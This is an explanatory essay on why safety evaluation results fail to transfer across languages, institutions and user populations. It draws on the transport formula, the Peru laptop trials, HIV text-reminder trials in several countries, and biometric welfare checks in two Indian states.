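# Why safety evaluations validated in one deployment context fail to transfer to others

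## What it means for a safety result to hold somewhere else

A safety evaluation is a test meant to show that a system does not cause specified harms, or causes them rarely enough. Companies that build language models run many of these tests before a release. They send the model requests for dangerous instructions, questions about medicines, or messages from people in distress, and count the answers that could hurt someone. They also add guardrails, which are safeguards that prevent or limit harm. A guardrail can be a refusal trained into the model, a separate model that labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, or a person who checks the output before anyone acts on it.

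A safety evaluation measures a model in a particular deployment context. That context includes the language of the prompts, the users the testers had in mind and, if the test took place in a clinic or an office, the staff, equipment and rules there. A change in any of these can change the rate of harm even if the model stays the same. Yet the result is usually a single figure, say 2% unsafe answers, which people tend to quote as if it described the model alone.

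Brian Gillo, in an essay for the Global Center on AI Governance, imagines a loan officer at a savings cooperative in rural Kenya. A credit-scoring model rates a farmer as high risk, largely because his family holds its land without a formal title. The officer looks at his repayments over two harvests and overrides the score. Gillo argues that published benchmarks test such models on tidy, fairly complete records and leave out unreliable connections, the officer herself, and borrowers whose transactions are scattered across several mobile-money services. The story is hypothetical, and Gillo has no figures on how often officers override a score, but it shows why the unit of analysis should be the model together with the officer. The cooperative reached a sensible decision because of its officer, and a lender that let the same model decide alone would have turned the farmer away.

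External validity is the degree to which a study's result holds for people and places outside the study. A careful study can have very little of it. If a hospital in Boston tests a symptom checker on 5,000 of its own patients and counts every error correctly, it learns a lot about how the checker performs for those patients but perhaps little about how it would perform at a health post in Malawi. A result transfers when it also holds in the second place.

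When a safety result fails to hold somewhere else, the cause is usually a change in language, institution or user population. A model may recognize a dangerous request in English but miss it in Hausa. The institution includes the organization, staff and rules around the technology. Two Indian states, for example, used biometric checks for welfare payments under different rules, with different consequences for the people entitled to the money. Users who are poorer, sicker or less used to computers than the testers will ask different questions and use the answers differently. These changes often occur together, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which of them caused the harm.

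### The arithmetic of moving a risk figure

Some failures of transfer need no theory beyond a weighted average. Suppose testers have split their results by group, and call a group *z*. Write *R(z)* for the risk they measured in that group. The risk in a new setting is then:

*risk in the new setting = sum over all groups z of R(z) × (share of z in the new setting)*

Statisticians who study how to generalize from trials call this a transport formula. In an example with invented numbers, a health chatbot answers questions in English and Swahili, and an answer counts as unsafe if it leaves the user with dangerous advice that nobody corrects.

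| | Unsafe answers | Share of test traffic | Share of new traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 90% | 20% |
| Swahili | 9% | 10% | 80% |
| Overall unsafe rate | | 1.8% | 7.4% |

In the test, the overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 9%, or 1.8%. In the new setting, it is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 9%, or 7.4%. The chatbot has not become worse in either language. The overall rate is higher because only 20% of conversations are in English, compared with 90% in the test, so the 1.8% average does not describe the service the new users get.

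If a developer published the two rates separately, anyone could redo this sum for their own users. Reporting results by group takes little effort and is very useful, but it works only under two conditions.

The formula requires that the testers measured every group that appears in the new setting. Suppose the new users write 20% of their messages in English, 50% in Swahili and 30% in Luganda, which the test left out. English and Swahili together contribute 4.7 percentage points of risk. Luganda could add anywhere from 0 to 30 points, so the formula shows only that the overall rate is between 4.7% and 34.7%. A group that the testers barely measured causes a milder version of this problem. If the original test had 1,000 conversations, only 100 were in Swahili, and 9 unsafe answers out of 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 16%. The estimate for the mostly Swahili setting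 then runs from roughly 4% to 13%, so a test that was large enough for the original setting is much too small for this one.

*R(z)* must also be the same in both settings, so a Swahili speaker in the new setting must run the same risk as a Swahili speaker in the test. This fails whenever the risk depends on something that nobody wrote down. Suppose a nurse at the test clinic read through each day's conversations and called back any patient who had received a worrying answer. She did this on her own initiative, so it was in no protocol, and she caught half of the bad answers in either language. Without her, the rates are 2% and 18%, and the new setting has an unsafe rate of 14.8%, which is twice what the formula predicted and could not be detected from the test data.

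Recording whether the nurse is present helps only if the test includes cases with and without her. The groups then become "Swahili, with call-back", "Swahili, without call-back" and so on. If the test clinic always had its nurse, the testers have no measurements for the groups without call-back, which is the missing-group problem again. Each extra feature of the setting that goes into *z* makes it more believable that *R(z)* is constant, but less likely that the test covered every *z*. More data from the same clinic can't solve this. Somebody has to test in a place where the nurse is absent, or know enough about how the clinic works to suspect that she matters.

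### What development projects put on record

Benchmark reports seldom mention people like the nurse, but they appear often in the older literature on information and communication technologies and development (ICTD). This field studies digital technology in poorer countries and communities, with projects in health, education, farming and other areas. *Transitioning Information and Communication Technology for Development (ICTD) Projects* (Walton, 2011) describes a young field without a settled theory, whose research consists largely of applied case studies and rarely looks for patterns across them. To look for such patterns, Walton spent four months in India with seven projects, including an advice service for farmers and a job-matching service for domestic workers. She observed the work and interviewed project leaders, partner organizations and the people the projects were meant to help.

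Records like hers show who kept the equipment running, whether people trusted the organization behind it, and what users asked for that nobody had planned, all of which a score leaves out. She found that the project leaders, who were experienced and expected trust to be an issue, still ran into credibility problems they had not foreseen. Similarly, knowing in general that language or staffing matters may not help safety testers much in guessing how it will matter in a given town. Her evidence can only suggest this, because it comes from seven projects in one country, all led by professional researchers.

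Richard Heeks's *Failure, Success and Improvisation of Information Systems Projects in Developing Countries* gives the best-known explanation of why such projects fail. It argues that most of them fail, totally or in part, because of a design-reality gap, a mismatch between what the design assumes and the reality of its users. The gap is likely to be wide when a system from one country is used in another, when the design assumes that work is orderly and technical but it actually depends on politics and habit, or when a system from private companies is used in a government office. Local people can narrow the gap by improvising, and Heeks gives their improvisation much of the credit where projects succeed.

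Walton ran into this kind of gap in Kyrgyzstan, before her study in India, when she helped a microfinance organization with more than 31,000 customers move its loan files from paper to computers. The plan was to give loan officers desktop computers, but the officers collected their information in clients' homes and workplaces. With desktops, they would have had to summon poor rural clients to an office with unreliable bus service, or write everything on paper and type it in later. The plan looked reasonable at headquarters, where the executives wanted detailed data. Walton learned of the conflict by talking to the officers.

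Guardrails depend on similar assumptions. Telling a user with a frightening symptom to "see a doctor today" helps only if the user can reach a doctor and pay for the visit. Human review requires a reviewer with time to read, and a refusal protects the user only if they don't then turn to a worse source. An evaluator who checks only whether the chatbot gave the approved reply will pass it even when these assumptions are false.

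Heeks's account explains failures too easily. Anyone who looks for a gap after a project has collapsed will find one, but successful projects have gaps too. *The origins of failure*, a later study of computerized ration cards in Kerala, south India, examines a harder case, in which people implemented systems well and the systems seemed to fit how users saw their own situation, but still disappointed the people with most at stake. It traces the chain of causes behind a gap. For someone planning a deployment, the idea is probably useful as a list of questions to ask in advance, though it does not predict how large a harm will be.

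### Pilotitis, and Uganda's halt

A pilot is a small first deployment, usually with extra staff, money and attention. People in the field complain of "pilotitis", running one pilot after another while hardly any grow into lasting services. *Establishing Standards to Evaluate the Impact of Integrating Digital Health* places the worst of it between about 2005 and 2010, when many small mobile-phone projects were meant to prove that an idea was feasible, with little regard for what a national service would need. Tania Prinsloo and Funmi Adebesin reviewed 25 papers and sorted the causes into local context, resources, business models and design-reality gaps, as summarized in ICTworks' *ICT4D Pilotitis Causes and Remedies Framework* (2024).

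The most famous case is Uganda, where projects for reporting drug shortages, tracking patients and equipping village health workers had multiplied with little coordination. In *A Ugandan mHealth Moratorium Is a Good Thing*, David McCann (2012), a technology specialist at UNICEF's Uganda office, described donors who each wanted their own branded software. One team might track medicine stocks with Samsung phones in Moroto and another with BlackBerries in Gulu, and the two probably could not share data. In January 2012 the health ministry stopped all new electronic health projects, except those given special approval, until it had drawn up a policy. James Zere, writing for the Ugandan health-rights group CEHURD, lists unsettled legal questions, including data protection, among the reasons. Mukooyo, Lutwama and colleagues (2015), some of whom worked at the ministry, emphasize the uncoordinated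 pilots and the need to get the most from public and donor money in *A mixed methods approach to prioritizing components of Uganda's eHealth environment*. Three years after the halt, the ministry was still consulting on the policy that was meant to end it. Pilots also kept multiplying. ICTworks' *Moving From e-Chaos to Uganda's New Digital Health Strategy* (2023) reports that the country had hosted more than 50 digital health pilots in a decade, many of them now redundant, and that the government was again calling for an end to them.

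The Ugandan ministry acted because the projects overlapped and did not connect. It had not found that their results were false, or that good results in one district had vanished in the next. *Beyond pilotitis* (Huang, Blaschke and Lucas, 2017) points out that pilots often understate their costs because the organizations running them leave out the unpaid help of their own staff, equipment donated by manufacturers, and discounts from phone companies. This links pilotitis to external validity because, like the call-back nurse, these forms of support help to produce the result, appear nowhere in the report, and are gone when the government takes over.

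Even a pilot that proves useful can be discontinued. Chang's *Unleashing Meaningful Breakthroughs* describes AloWeather, a service from the charity CARE that texted weather forecasts to ethnic-minority farmers in Vietnam. In the first year, crop yields rose significantly compared with a control site. But the service cost far more than anyone would pay, and it stopped when the grant ran out.

Some systems do reach national scale. Huang and colleagues describe China's reporting system for infectious diseases, which the government set up for about $100 million after the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003. By the end of 2010, 68,000 health facilities were using it. But in 2007, about 29% of township facilities had to phone their reports to another institution that had an internet connection. This added a chance of error that a test at a well-equipped hospital would not have shown.

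AI projects may be repeating the pattern. In an essay on AI in development, Fairless cites a survey by the Community Health Impact Coalition, an association of health-worker organizations. About 60% of the charity-run community health worker programmes surveyed used an AI tool, but only one programme of 28 reported meaningful integration with the public health system. Two-thirds of the organizations said the systems they worked in were not ready for AI.

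### One Laptop per Child in Peru

Researchers followed Peru's laptop programme from a celebrated pilot to a randomized trial and then for another decade, which is rare for a technology. Nicholas Negroponte, the former director of the MIT Media Lab, founded One Laptop per Child in 2005 to give children in poor countries a cheap, sturdy computer of their own, the XO. He advertised it at $100, but governments paid closer to $200.

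Peru tried the laptops in Arahuay, an Andean village of 800 people. Six months later, in December 2007, Frank Bajak's Associated Press article *One Laptop Per Child a hit in Peruvian village* reported that doubts about the idea "evaporate as quickly as the morning dew" there. Fifty primary pupils had laptops and could hardly put them down. A teacher had her first-graders search the internet for pictures of invertebrates, and ten more children enrolled when their families heard that the laptops were coming. Peru had by then ordered more than 272,000. Bajak also reported critics' worries that poorly trained teachers would not cope and that there was no technical support. Later, OLPC News' *Impressive and Tantalizing Results from OLPC Peru* relayed a bigger claim, that reading comprehension had improved by about 50%, but added that nobody could accept such a figure without a report on how it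 came about.

The schools in the national programme were not much like Arahuay's. In *Logistics unhinge Peru's laptop dreams* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2013), Oscar Becerra, the official in charge, recalled the plan as "Let's begin with the poorest and the most remote." In the first phase the government favoured schools with electricity and an internet connection. It then dropped the internet requirement because most of the remaining schools in the poorest areas had no connection. *OLPC in Peru*, by Christoph Derndorfer, who visited the programme, cites an evaluation that found 1.4% of the schools online and almost 5% without electricity. Teachers were expected to fix simple software faults themselves, using English commands and a USB stick that many did not own. Spare parts from Lima often took more than three months to arrive. In many schools the children used the laptops much less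 after two or three months, and when they did use them, they mostly copied text from the blackboard.

Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2012), in *Technology and Child Development*, ran the first randomized evaluation of the laptop programme, in 319 rural schools. After about 15 months, the schools randomly assigned to the programme had 1.18 computers per pupil, against 0.12 in the others, and 82% of their pupils had used a computer at school in the past week, against 26%. Despite this greater access and use, the programme had no detectable effect on mathematics and language scores (0.003 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.11 either way). Its pupils scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on tests of general reasoning, though the evidence for that difference was borderline.

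*Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) addressed the possibility that 15 months was too short for teachers to learn how to use the laptops. It used ten years of school records from a different sample of 531 rural primary schools, 296 of them randomly assigned to the programme, and found no significant effect on achievement. The researchers' summary, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (2026), rules out any average gain above 0.05 standard deviations in the second-grade exams from 2009 to 2016. The share of pupils who moved up to the next grade each year fell by one percentage point, but this result is fragile. According to VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025), it is significant at the 5% level on its own, but barely at the 10% level once the researchers adjust for having tested several outcomes. The laptops made no difference to whether pupils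 finished school or went to university.

The government began sending some laptops to the control schools in 2011, and by 2019 they had 0.4 per pupil, which could have hidden a benefit. But Cueto and colleagues find the same result in the earlier years, when the two groups of schools differed most. Their 2013 survey of 140 schools, reported in the working-paper version, *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024), suggests what went wrong. Teachers in the programme were 35 percentage points more likely to have had training with the XO, but they were no better at using it. Pupils became much more skilled with the XO but hardly more skilled with an ordinary computer.

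No one has shown that the laptops improved learning in Arahuay, so we can't say that this benefit failed to transfer. The reports from the village described enthusiasm, use and rising enrolment. These are proxy measures, which are easy to observe and stand in for the outcome that matters. Enthusiasm and use did carry over to the other schools, at least for a while, but the trials found no improvement in learning. A safety evaluation can go wrong in the same way if it counts refusals or correct warnings and never checks whether anyone came to harm.

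Cristia and colleagues cite two studies that allow a rough comparison with other countries. A study of 27 schools in Uruguay found gains in both mathematics and language, while one of 26 schools in Nepal found no gain in mathematics and a loss in language. Neither study was randomized, so differences between the schools may account for part of the contrast. Still, the laptop was the same in both, and nobody could have predicted these results from the laptop alone.

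The comparison with ICTD is of limited use for questions of safety. Most of its records cover whether a project brought a benefit or outlasted its funding, and few were designed to count harms. A laptop that teaches nothing wastes about $200 in a country that spent about $438 a year on each primary pupil, but it leaves the pupil roughly where she was. A guardrail that fails can leave someone worse off than if the system had never been introduced. Serious harms are also often rare. An average across 531 schools can establish whether test scores rose, but small studies miss rare harms. If a pilot with 300 users records no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 10,000 people in a national programme with a million users.

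## Text-message reminders for HIV treatment in Kenya, Cameroon, India and Uganda

Text-message reminders for people with HIV are a rare case in which researchers ran randomized trials of nearly the same technology in several countries. Antiretroviral drugs stop the virus from multiplying, but patients have to take them every day for life. If they miss too many doses, the virus can rebound and become resistant, and the replacement drugs are costly and often unavailable in poor countries. The texts, which cost about five US cents each, are a safeguard meant to catch patients who are starting to miss doses.

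### Two successes in Kenya

*Effects of a mobile phone short message service on antiretroviral treatment adherence* (Lester, Ritvo and colleagues, 2010) reports the WelTel Kenya1 trial, which followed 538 adults starting treatment at three clinics, two in Nairobi and one in a rural district. Every Monday a nurse or clinical officer texted the 273 patients in the intervention group, usually just "Mambo?", which is Kiswahili for "How are you?" Patients had 48 hours to answer that they were fine or had a problem. The clinician phoned everyone who reported a problem or didn't reply. At both the six-month and twelve-month visits, 62% of the texted patients said they had taken more than 95% of their recent doses, compared with 50% of the control group. Blood tests at twelve months found the virus suppressed in 57% of the texted patients and 48% of the control group.

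*Weekly text messages improve HIV drug adherence in Kenya*, an article from the HIV news service aidsmap, describes a simpler trial by Cristian Pop-Eleches and colleagues with 431 adults at a rural health centre in western Kenya. Everyone, including the control group, received a mobile phone and credit. The other groups also got a daily or weekly text, either "This is your reminder" or a longer version with some encouragement. Patients could not reply. An electronic cap on the pill bottle recorded each opening. Weekly reminders raised the share of patients with at least 90% adherence over the year by 13 to 16 percentage points. In the main comparison, 53% of patients who received weekly reminders reached that level, against 40% of the control group. Daily reminders had no effect, and adding encouragement did not improve adherence.

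Both results are weaker than they look. Lester and colleagues counted patients with missing data as failures, a cautious choice that can mislead when one group has more of them. Adherence data were missing for 45% of the control group and 32% of the texted group. Among patients who reported at both visits, adherence was 91% in each group, so the whole gain came from counting the missing patients as failures. The effect on the virus held up better. Among patients who had a blood test, the virus was suppressed in 75% of the texted group and 66% of the control group. For the other trial, *Interventions to improve antiretroviral therapy adherence among adolescents*, a review of such studies, reports that neither type of weekly message was significantly better than no message when tested separately (p = 0.07 and 0.08). The difference was significant only when the two weekly groups were combined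 (p = 0.03), and it probably would not have remained so after correction for the number of comparisons.

Lester and colleagues wrote that it was not yet known whether their result applied to other countries. They also believed that the effect of timely support from a health professional "is universal".

### Trials that found no benefit

Mbuagbaw, Thabane and colleagues (2012), in *The Cameroon Mobile Phone SMS (CAMPS) Trial*, randomized 200 patients at a large clinic in Yaoundé and followed them for six months. Lester was a co-author, so the team knew the Kenyan design firsthand. The weekly messages were motivational. One told patients that they were important to their families, asked them to remember their medication and gave a number to call. Of the 101 patients who got the texts, 48 called or wrote back, but replies were optional, and not replying did not trigger a call. At six months,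 71% rated their own adherence above 95%, against 67% of the control group. Half of the Cameroonian patients had been on treatment for about two years or more, while the Kenyan patients were just starting. The clinic already offered regular counselling and, for some patients, home visits.

Rodrigues, Shet and colleagues (2012), in *Supporting Adherence to Antiretroviral Therapy with Mobile Phone Reminders*, piloted the reminders with patients in southern India. According to the review *mHealth Interventions to Promote Anti-Retroviral Adherence in HIV*, the pilot had 150 patients and adherence rose from 85% to 91%, but there was no control group. Shet, De Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of mobile telephone reminders on treatment outcome in HIV*, then ran a randomized trial with 631 adults starting treatment at three clinics. Before the trial's results came out, a Cochrane review panel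 had concluded from the Kenyan trials that phone reminders can help, and the World Health Organization had encouraged national programmes to explore using them more widely.

The Indian system made an automated call to each patient once a week, in a language and at an hour the patient had chosen. The call asked whether the patient had taken the previous day's pills, and the patient pressed 1 or 2 to answer. If there was no answer, the system tried up to three more times within 24 hours. A picture message followed four days later. Over 96 weeks, treatment failed to keep the virus under control in 49 patients who got the reminders and 49 who did not. By pill count, 73% of those who got the reminders took at least 95% of their pills, compared with 78% of those who did not. Patients in both groups had up to three counselling sessions before treatment, and *The phone reminder is important*, a study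 of patients' views within the trial, describes further counselling at each monthly refill. Because adherence was already this high, reminders could not have raised it much.

The Ugandan trial followed the Kenyan designs most deliberately. Linnemayr, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Text Messaging for Improving Antiretroviral Therapy Adherence*, enrolled 332 patients aged 15 to 22 at two clinics in Kampala and followed them for 48 weeks. One group received the message "We hope you are feeling well today" every Sunday morning. A second group received the same message with a request to reply 1 if well or 2 if unwell. Staff phoned patients who replied 2, but those who didn't reply only got another text. Mean adherence, measured by electronic pill-bottle caps, was 64% with the plain message, 61% with the reply option and 67% among patients who received neither message.

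A later trial in Nairobi used the WelTel service but tested a different outcome, whether weekly messages would keep people coming to the clinic during their first year of HIV care. WelTel Kenya1 had provided some evidence that they might, since 6% of the texted patients were lost to follow-up, against 10% of the others, though chance could explain the difference. The new trial enrolled 700 people at two clinics in informal settlements between 2013 and 2015. An automated service sent the texts, patients again had 48 hours to respond, and there were still follow-up calls. After a year, 79% of the texted group and 81% of the control group were in care. However, patients in both groups could get up to two phone calls after a missed appointment, so the control group already had some of what WelTel offered.

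The trials also recorded harms. A message from an HIV clinic can reveal a patient's infection to a partner or relative. Lester and colleagues recorded no such breach among their 273 texted patients. In Cameroon, one woman left the trial because she felt the messages had compromised her secret, and in the later Nairobi trial a partner's suspicion about the texts and calls led to a domestic dispute. In India, six of the 286 patients who answered a questionnaire worried about intrusion or privacy. The absence of breaches in the first trial is consistent with these reports and did not prove that the messages could not expose a patient, because 273 patients are too few to rule out a rare harm.

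### Whether the trials simply missed an effect

A small trial can easily miss a real benefit, so a result that is not statistically significant does not prove that the reminders failed. A 95% confidence interval gives, roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data. The intervals below are calculated from each trial's published counts or percentages.

| Trial | Outcome | With messages | Without | Difference in points (95% interval) |
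|---|---|---|---|---|
| WelTel Kenya1 | Over 95% of doses, self-reported | 62% | 50% | +12 (3 to 20) |
| Pop-Eleches, weekly texts | At least 90%, electronic cap | 53% | 40% | +13 (2 to 24) |
| Cameroon | Over 95%, self-rated | 71% | 67% | +5 (−8 to 17) |
| India | At least 95%, pill count | 73% | 78% | −5 (−12 to 2) |
| Uganda, both message groups | At least 90%, electronic cap | 22% | 24% | −2 (−12 to 8) |
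| Later WelTel trial | In care after a year | 79% | 81% | −2 (−8 to 4) |

The objection is right about Cameroon. Mbuagbaw and colleagues planned their trial to detect a gain of 20 points, and their result is compatible with a gain as large as WelTel's, so it shouldn't count as evidence that the Kenyan result failed to transfer. The intervals for India and Uganda exclude gains of 12 or 13 points, although there could still be a benefit of a few points in Uganda.

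The Indian result is weaker for the virus than for adherence. The risk of treatment failure with the calls was 0.98 times the risk without them, but the confidence interval runs from 0.67 to 1.47. The ratio in WelTel Kenya1 was 0.84, well inside that range. Shet and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 70% cut, so they overstate their case when they argue that the equal number of failures in the two groups makes a missed effect very unlikely.

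Pooling the five trials of adherence gives limited evidence that the effect really varied. If they all shared one true effect, chance would scatter their results this widely less than 1% of the time. But this figure depends on counting WelTel's missing patients as failures. Counting only the WelTel patients who reported at both visits eliminates that trial's gain and raises the probability to about 10%. It is therefore possible that weekly messages do little anywhere and that the Kenyan trials were somewhat lucky, in which case there was hardly any benefit to transfer.

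Results from other countries are just as mixed. Haberer, Musiimenta and colleagues (2016), in *Short message service (SMS) reminders and real-time adherence monitoring*, note that text reminders improved adherence in Nigeria but not in Brazil. Texts triggered by a late or missed dose improved adherence in China but not in South Africa.

### Which differences the trials can separate

A trial can isolate the effect of a feature only if researchers randomize that feature. Pop-Eleches and colleagues randomized the frequency and wording of the messages, and Linnemayr and colleagues randomized the option to reply. In Kampala, that option did not raise adherence, at least among patients who answered only 28% of the messages. No trial in the table randomized the clinician's phone call. Researchers could do so by sending everyone the same "Mambo?" and then calling a random half of the patients who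 did not reply.

The trials differed in several other ways. Compared with patients in WelTel Kenya1, the Ugandan patients were younger and had been at their clinics for more than six years on average. They also joined in 2014, when text messages were no longer a novelty, and got no call if they ignored one. Linnemayr and colleagues list these differences but can't tell from their data which ones mattered.

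Other trials rule out some simple explanations. Country alone can't explain the results, because Haberer and colleagues found a gain in rural Uganda, while another Ugandan trial found none. They gave 62 adults who were starting treatment a pill container that reported each opening over the phone network. Those who also got scheduled reminders, daily for a month and then weekly for two, had adherence 11 percentage points higher than those with the container alone. Time on treatment seems to explain more of the results, though not all of them. This trial and both Kenyan successes enrolled people who were just starting, while the Cameroonian and Ugandan trials with no benefit enrolled people who had been in care for years. However, the Indian trial found no benefit even though its patients were also just starting. Good existing counselling may explain the Indian result, since most patients there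 already took nearly all their pills, but it can't explain the result in Kampala, where only 24% of the control group reached 90% adherence.

Clinicians' calls to patients who did not reply also do not fully explain why the trials' results differed. The trials in Cameroon, India and Uganda had no such calls and found no benefit. But Pop-Eleches and colleagues improved adherence with one-way texts, and follow-up calls in the later Nairobi trial did not keep more people in care.

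### The person behind the message

A mechanism is the chain of events by which an intervention produces its effect. WelTel Kenya1 had at least three plausible mechanisms. The text may have reminded people to take their pills. The expectation of a reply may have made them feel that somebody was looking out for them. Or the phone calls may have caught side effects and other problems before patients gave up on treatment. A clinic needs only software to reproduce the first mechanism, but the third requires a clinician with the time to call and the knowledge to help.

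van der Kop, Karanja and colleagues (2012), in *In-Depth Analysis of Patient-Clinician Cell Phone Communication*, went through the trial's logs. Patients reported a problem in 3% of weekly exchanges, mostly a medical one, and failed to answer on time in 31%. When staff phoned the silent patients, they could not reach them about half the time, though most were back in touch later. Of the 194 patients who named the greatest benefit of the service, 54% said that it reminded them to take their medication, 22% mentioned the feeling that somebody cared, and 10% quick access to advice. So the patients mostly credited the part that is easy to copy. Their answers are weak evidence, however, because a patient can't tell what she would have done without the calls.

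However, Linnemayr and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Wald and colleagues in which two-way messages improved adherence more than one-way messages. Some of those two-way programmes used replies only to lead into a phone call or counselling, so the comparison does not separate the effect of two-way messaging from the effect of talking to a person. Shet and colleagues cite another review, in which simple reminders did little for people with chronic illnesses and the programmes that worked were more complex, often with phone calls from staff. The calls probably helped in WelTel Kenya1, although nobody has shown that they did.

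The Ugandan team deliberately left out the calls to patients who did not reply. They wanted to test the message without the conversation, and to keep the service cheap enough for clinics with few staff. The published Kenyan figures understated how much work the calls would take. Lester and colleagues estimated that one nurse could look after 1,000 patients by text and expect to phone only 33 a week, but this counts only the patients who reported a problem. Under the trial's own rules, the nurse would also have to phone everyone who had not answered, which would add about 315 calls a week at the non-response rate they recorded.

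## Biometric checks on welfare payments in two Indian states

A fingerprint check on welfare payments can do more direct harm than a text message, because when it fails, someone entitled to wages or food may go home without them. Governments use these checks to guard against fraud. A machine compares the claimant's finger with a stored print, so an official can't collect money in the name of a person who is absent or doesn't exist. But fingerprints wear down with age and manual work, machines break, and records contain mistakes. An exclusion error occurs when a safeguard shuts out someone entitled to a service. What happens next depends on the fallback, the arrangement for when the system or its safeguard fails.

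Two Indian states introduced fingerprint checks a few years apart, and the same three economists ran a large randomized trial in each. In Andhra Pradesh, theft fell and the economists found no sign that people lost access to their benefits. In Jharkhand, the check alone did not reduce theft, and some households lost part of their food.

### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

Andhra Pradesh used the check in two programmes. One was the national employment scheme, which guarantees every rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year. The other paid pensions, usually about $3 a month, to groups such as widows and the elderly poor. In the employment scheme, a local official called a field assistant recorded who had worked. If a worker had earned 100 rupees, the field assistant could report 150, give the worker 90 and keep 60. He could also claim wages in the names of real people who had done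 no work and knew nothing about the claim. Many workers, especially those who could not read, let the field assistant keep their post-office passbooks and withdraw the cash for them.

To get a smartcard, a beneficiary gave her fingerprints, usually all ten, and had her photograph taken. The prints and her bank details went onto a chip in the card. On payday she put the card into a small machine operated by a woman from her village, whom the bank's contractor had hired. The machine prompted her to scan one finger, chosen at random, and compared the scan with the prints on the card. If they matched, the operator paid out the cash and the machine printed a receipt. The comparison needed no network connection.

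A village switched to the card system once 40% of its beneficiaries had cards. People without cards collected their money from the same woman, who checked their papers, paid them from a printed list and took a fingerprint stamp as a receipt. People with cards could still be paid if the machine broke down or did not recognize them.

For *Building State Capacity* (2016), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar worked with the state to randomize the order in which 157 subdistricts, with about 19 million people, received the system. After two years, only about half of the payments in the first group of subdistricts went to people with cards, and some of those went through without a fingerprint match. The economists compared everyone in these subdistricts, with or without a card, against people in subdistricts still waiting for the system. Workers in the first group spent 22 minutes (20%) less collecting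 each payment and waited 6 to 10 days less than the usual 34 days for their money.

Households' weekly earnings from the scheme also rose by 24%, while government spending did not change significantly. Leakage, the share of spending that never reached beneficiaries, fell from about 31% to 18%. The size of that fall is uncertain (p = 0.11) because the economists had to correct for households that held several job cards, but the evidence for the rise in earnings is stronger. Leakage from pensions fell by 2.8 percentage points, or nearly half.

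The economists looked for exclusion in several ways. The share of households with work under the scheme rose by 7 percentage points, from 42%, and the number of people enrolled for pensions did not change. At each point in the distribution of payments, households in the first group did at least as well as those in the comparison group. This is good evidence against widespread harm, but some households may still have lost out. The survey did not follow individual households over time, so a larger number of gains could hide a few exclusions.

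The reform changed both the method of checking identity and the people who handed out the money. Muralidharan and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by comparing people with and without cards in villages that had switched. Both groups were paid faster, probably because someone in the village now paid them. Leakage fell only among people with cards, which suggests that the fingerprint check reduced it. The economists did not randomize who had a card, so this comparison is weaker than the main one, but it implies that a state that copied only the fingerprint check would miss much of the benefit.

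### Ration checks in Jharkhand

Jharkhand began introducing biometric checks on food rations in 2016. India's Public Distribution System sells heavily subsidized grain, typically 5 kg per person a month, through local ration shops. Each household has a ration card and belongs to one shop, whose dealer receives the grain from the government.

The state used Aadhaar, India's national identity system, which gives each resident a 12-digit number and stores their fingerprints and iris scans in a central database. A household first had to link, or "seed", its ration card with a member's Aadhaar number. At the shop, a member of the household put a finger on the dealer's machine, which sent the scan over the mobile network to the central database. If the database confirmed the match, the dealer could record the sale and hand over the grain. Some shops with very poor reception used machines that stored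 the scans and uploaded them later. If a match failed, the main backup was a one-time password texted to the phone number on the person's Aadhaar record.

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) evaluated the reform in 132 subdistricts, with a sample designed to represent about 15 million beneficiaries. Of these subdistricts, 87 were chosen by lottery to get the machines first, and the other 45 got them later. The check by itself changed neither leakage, which stayed at about 20% of households' entitlements, nor the average value of what households received. The cost to households of collecting their rations, in time and money, rose by 17%, partly because they made more trips that ended without any grain.

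Although the average was unchanged, benefits fell by around 10% for the roughly 23% of beneficiaries who had not linked their cards when the check began. If everyone else received the same as before, the overall average would fall by only 2.3%, which is easy to miss in a survey. As in the chatbot example, the problem is visible only in the results by group.

### Why the cost of stopping theft reached households

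In July 2017 the Jharkhand government began a second reform, called reconciliation. Until then it had sent every dealer enough grain for all his customers, regardless of how much he had handed out. Now it used the machines' records to calculate how much grain he should still have, and subtracted that from his next delivery. A dealer who was supposed to distribute 100 kg but recorded only 70 kg of sales would get 70 kg the next month.

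The government also applied the rule to the past. In the subdistricts that got the machines first, it counted grain left unsold over 11 months, and the average dealer's records showed more than 7.7 tonnes, roughly a month's supply. Much of this grain had probably been stolen or had spoiled. If a dealer needs 100 kg for his customers and the records show 100 kg left over, the government sends him nothing. If he sold 80 kg of that grain months ago, he has 20 kg to hand out, and his customers lose the other 80 kg. They can't go to another shop, and he has little reason to buy grain at the market price to replace it.

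In *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2022) report that the value of rice and wheat sent to the shops fell by 31% in the first month. The share of households that received no rice or wheat rose by 10 percentage points. Dealers and customers complained, and the government suspended the policy within four months, then reinstated it in August 2018. Across the two reforms, 1.5 to 2 million people with a legitimate claim lost access to their benefits at some point.

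### The dispute over leakage

There was a public argument over whether reconciliation had at least reduced theft. The economists Drèze, Khera and Somanchi, with a fourth researcher, had earlier surveyed 890 households in Jharkhand and concluded that the fingerprint check caused "pain without gain". The randomized trial supported this conclusion, but in September 2020 the three economists published a critique of how its results had been presented to the public. Articles and a tweet about the trial said that leakage had fallen, without making clear that this finding came from comparing leakage before and after reconciliation, which the government had introduced everywhere at once.

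They also doubted that the fall in leakage meant much. They thought the government had briefly recovered grain that dealers had taken earlier. A dealer who hands out grain he held back in the spring reduces measured leakage in July, but only until that stock runs out. By the fourth month, they calculated, leakage was above its earlier trend while households were still receiving less. They also criticized the use of figures from the first month, when households bore about a third of the cut in grain, compared with about half over all four months.

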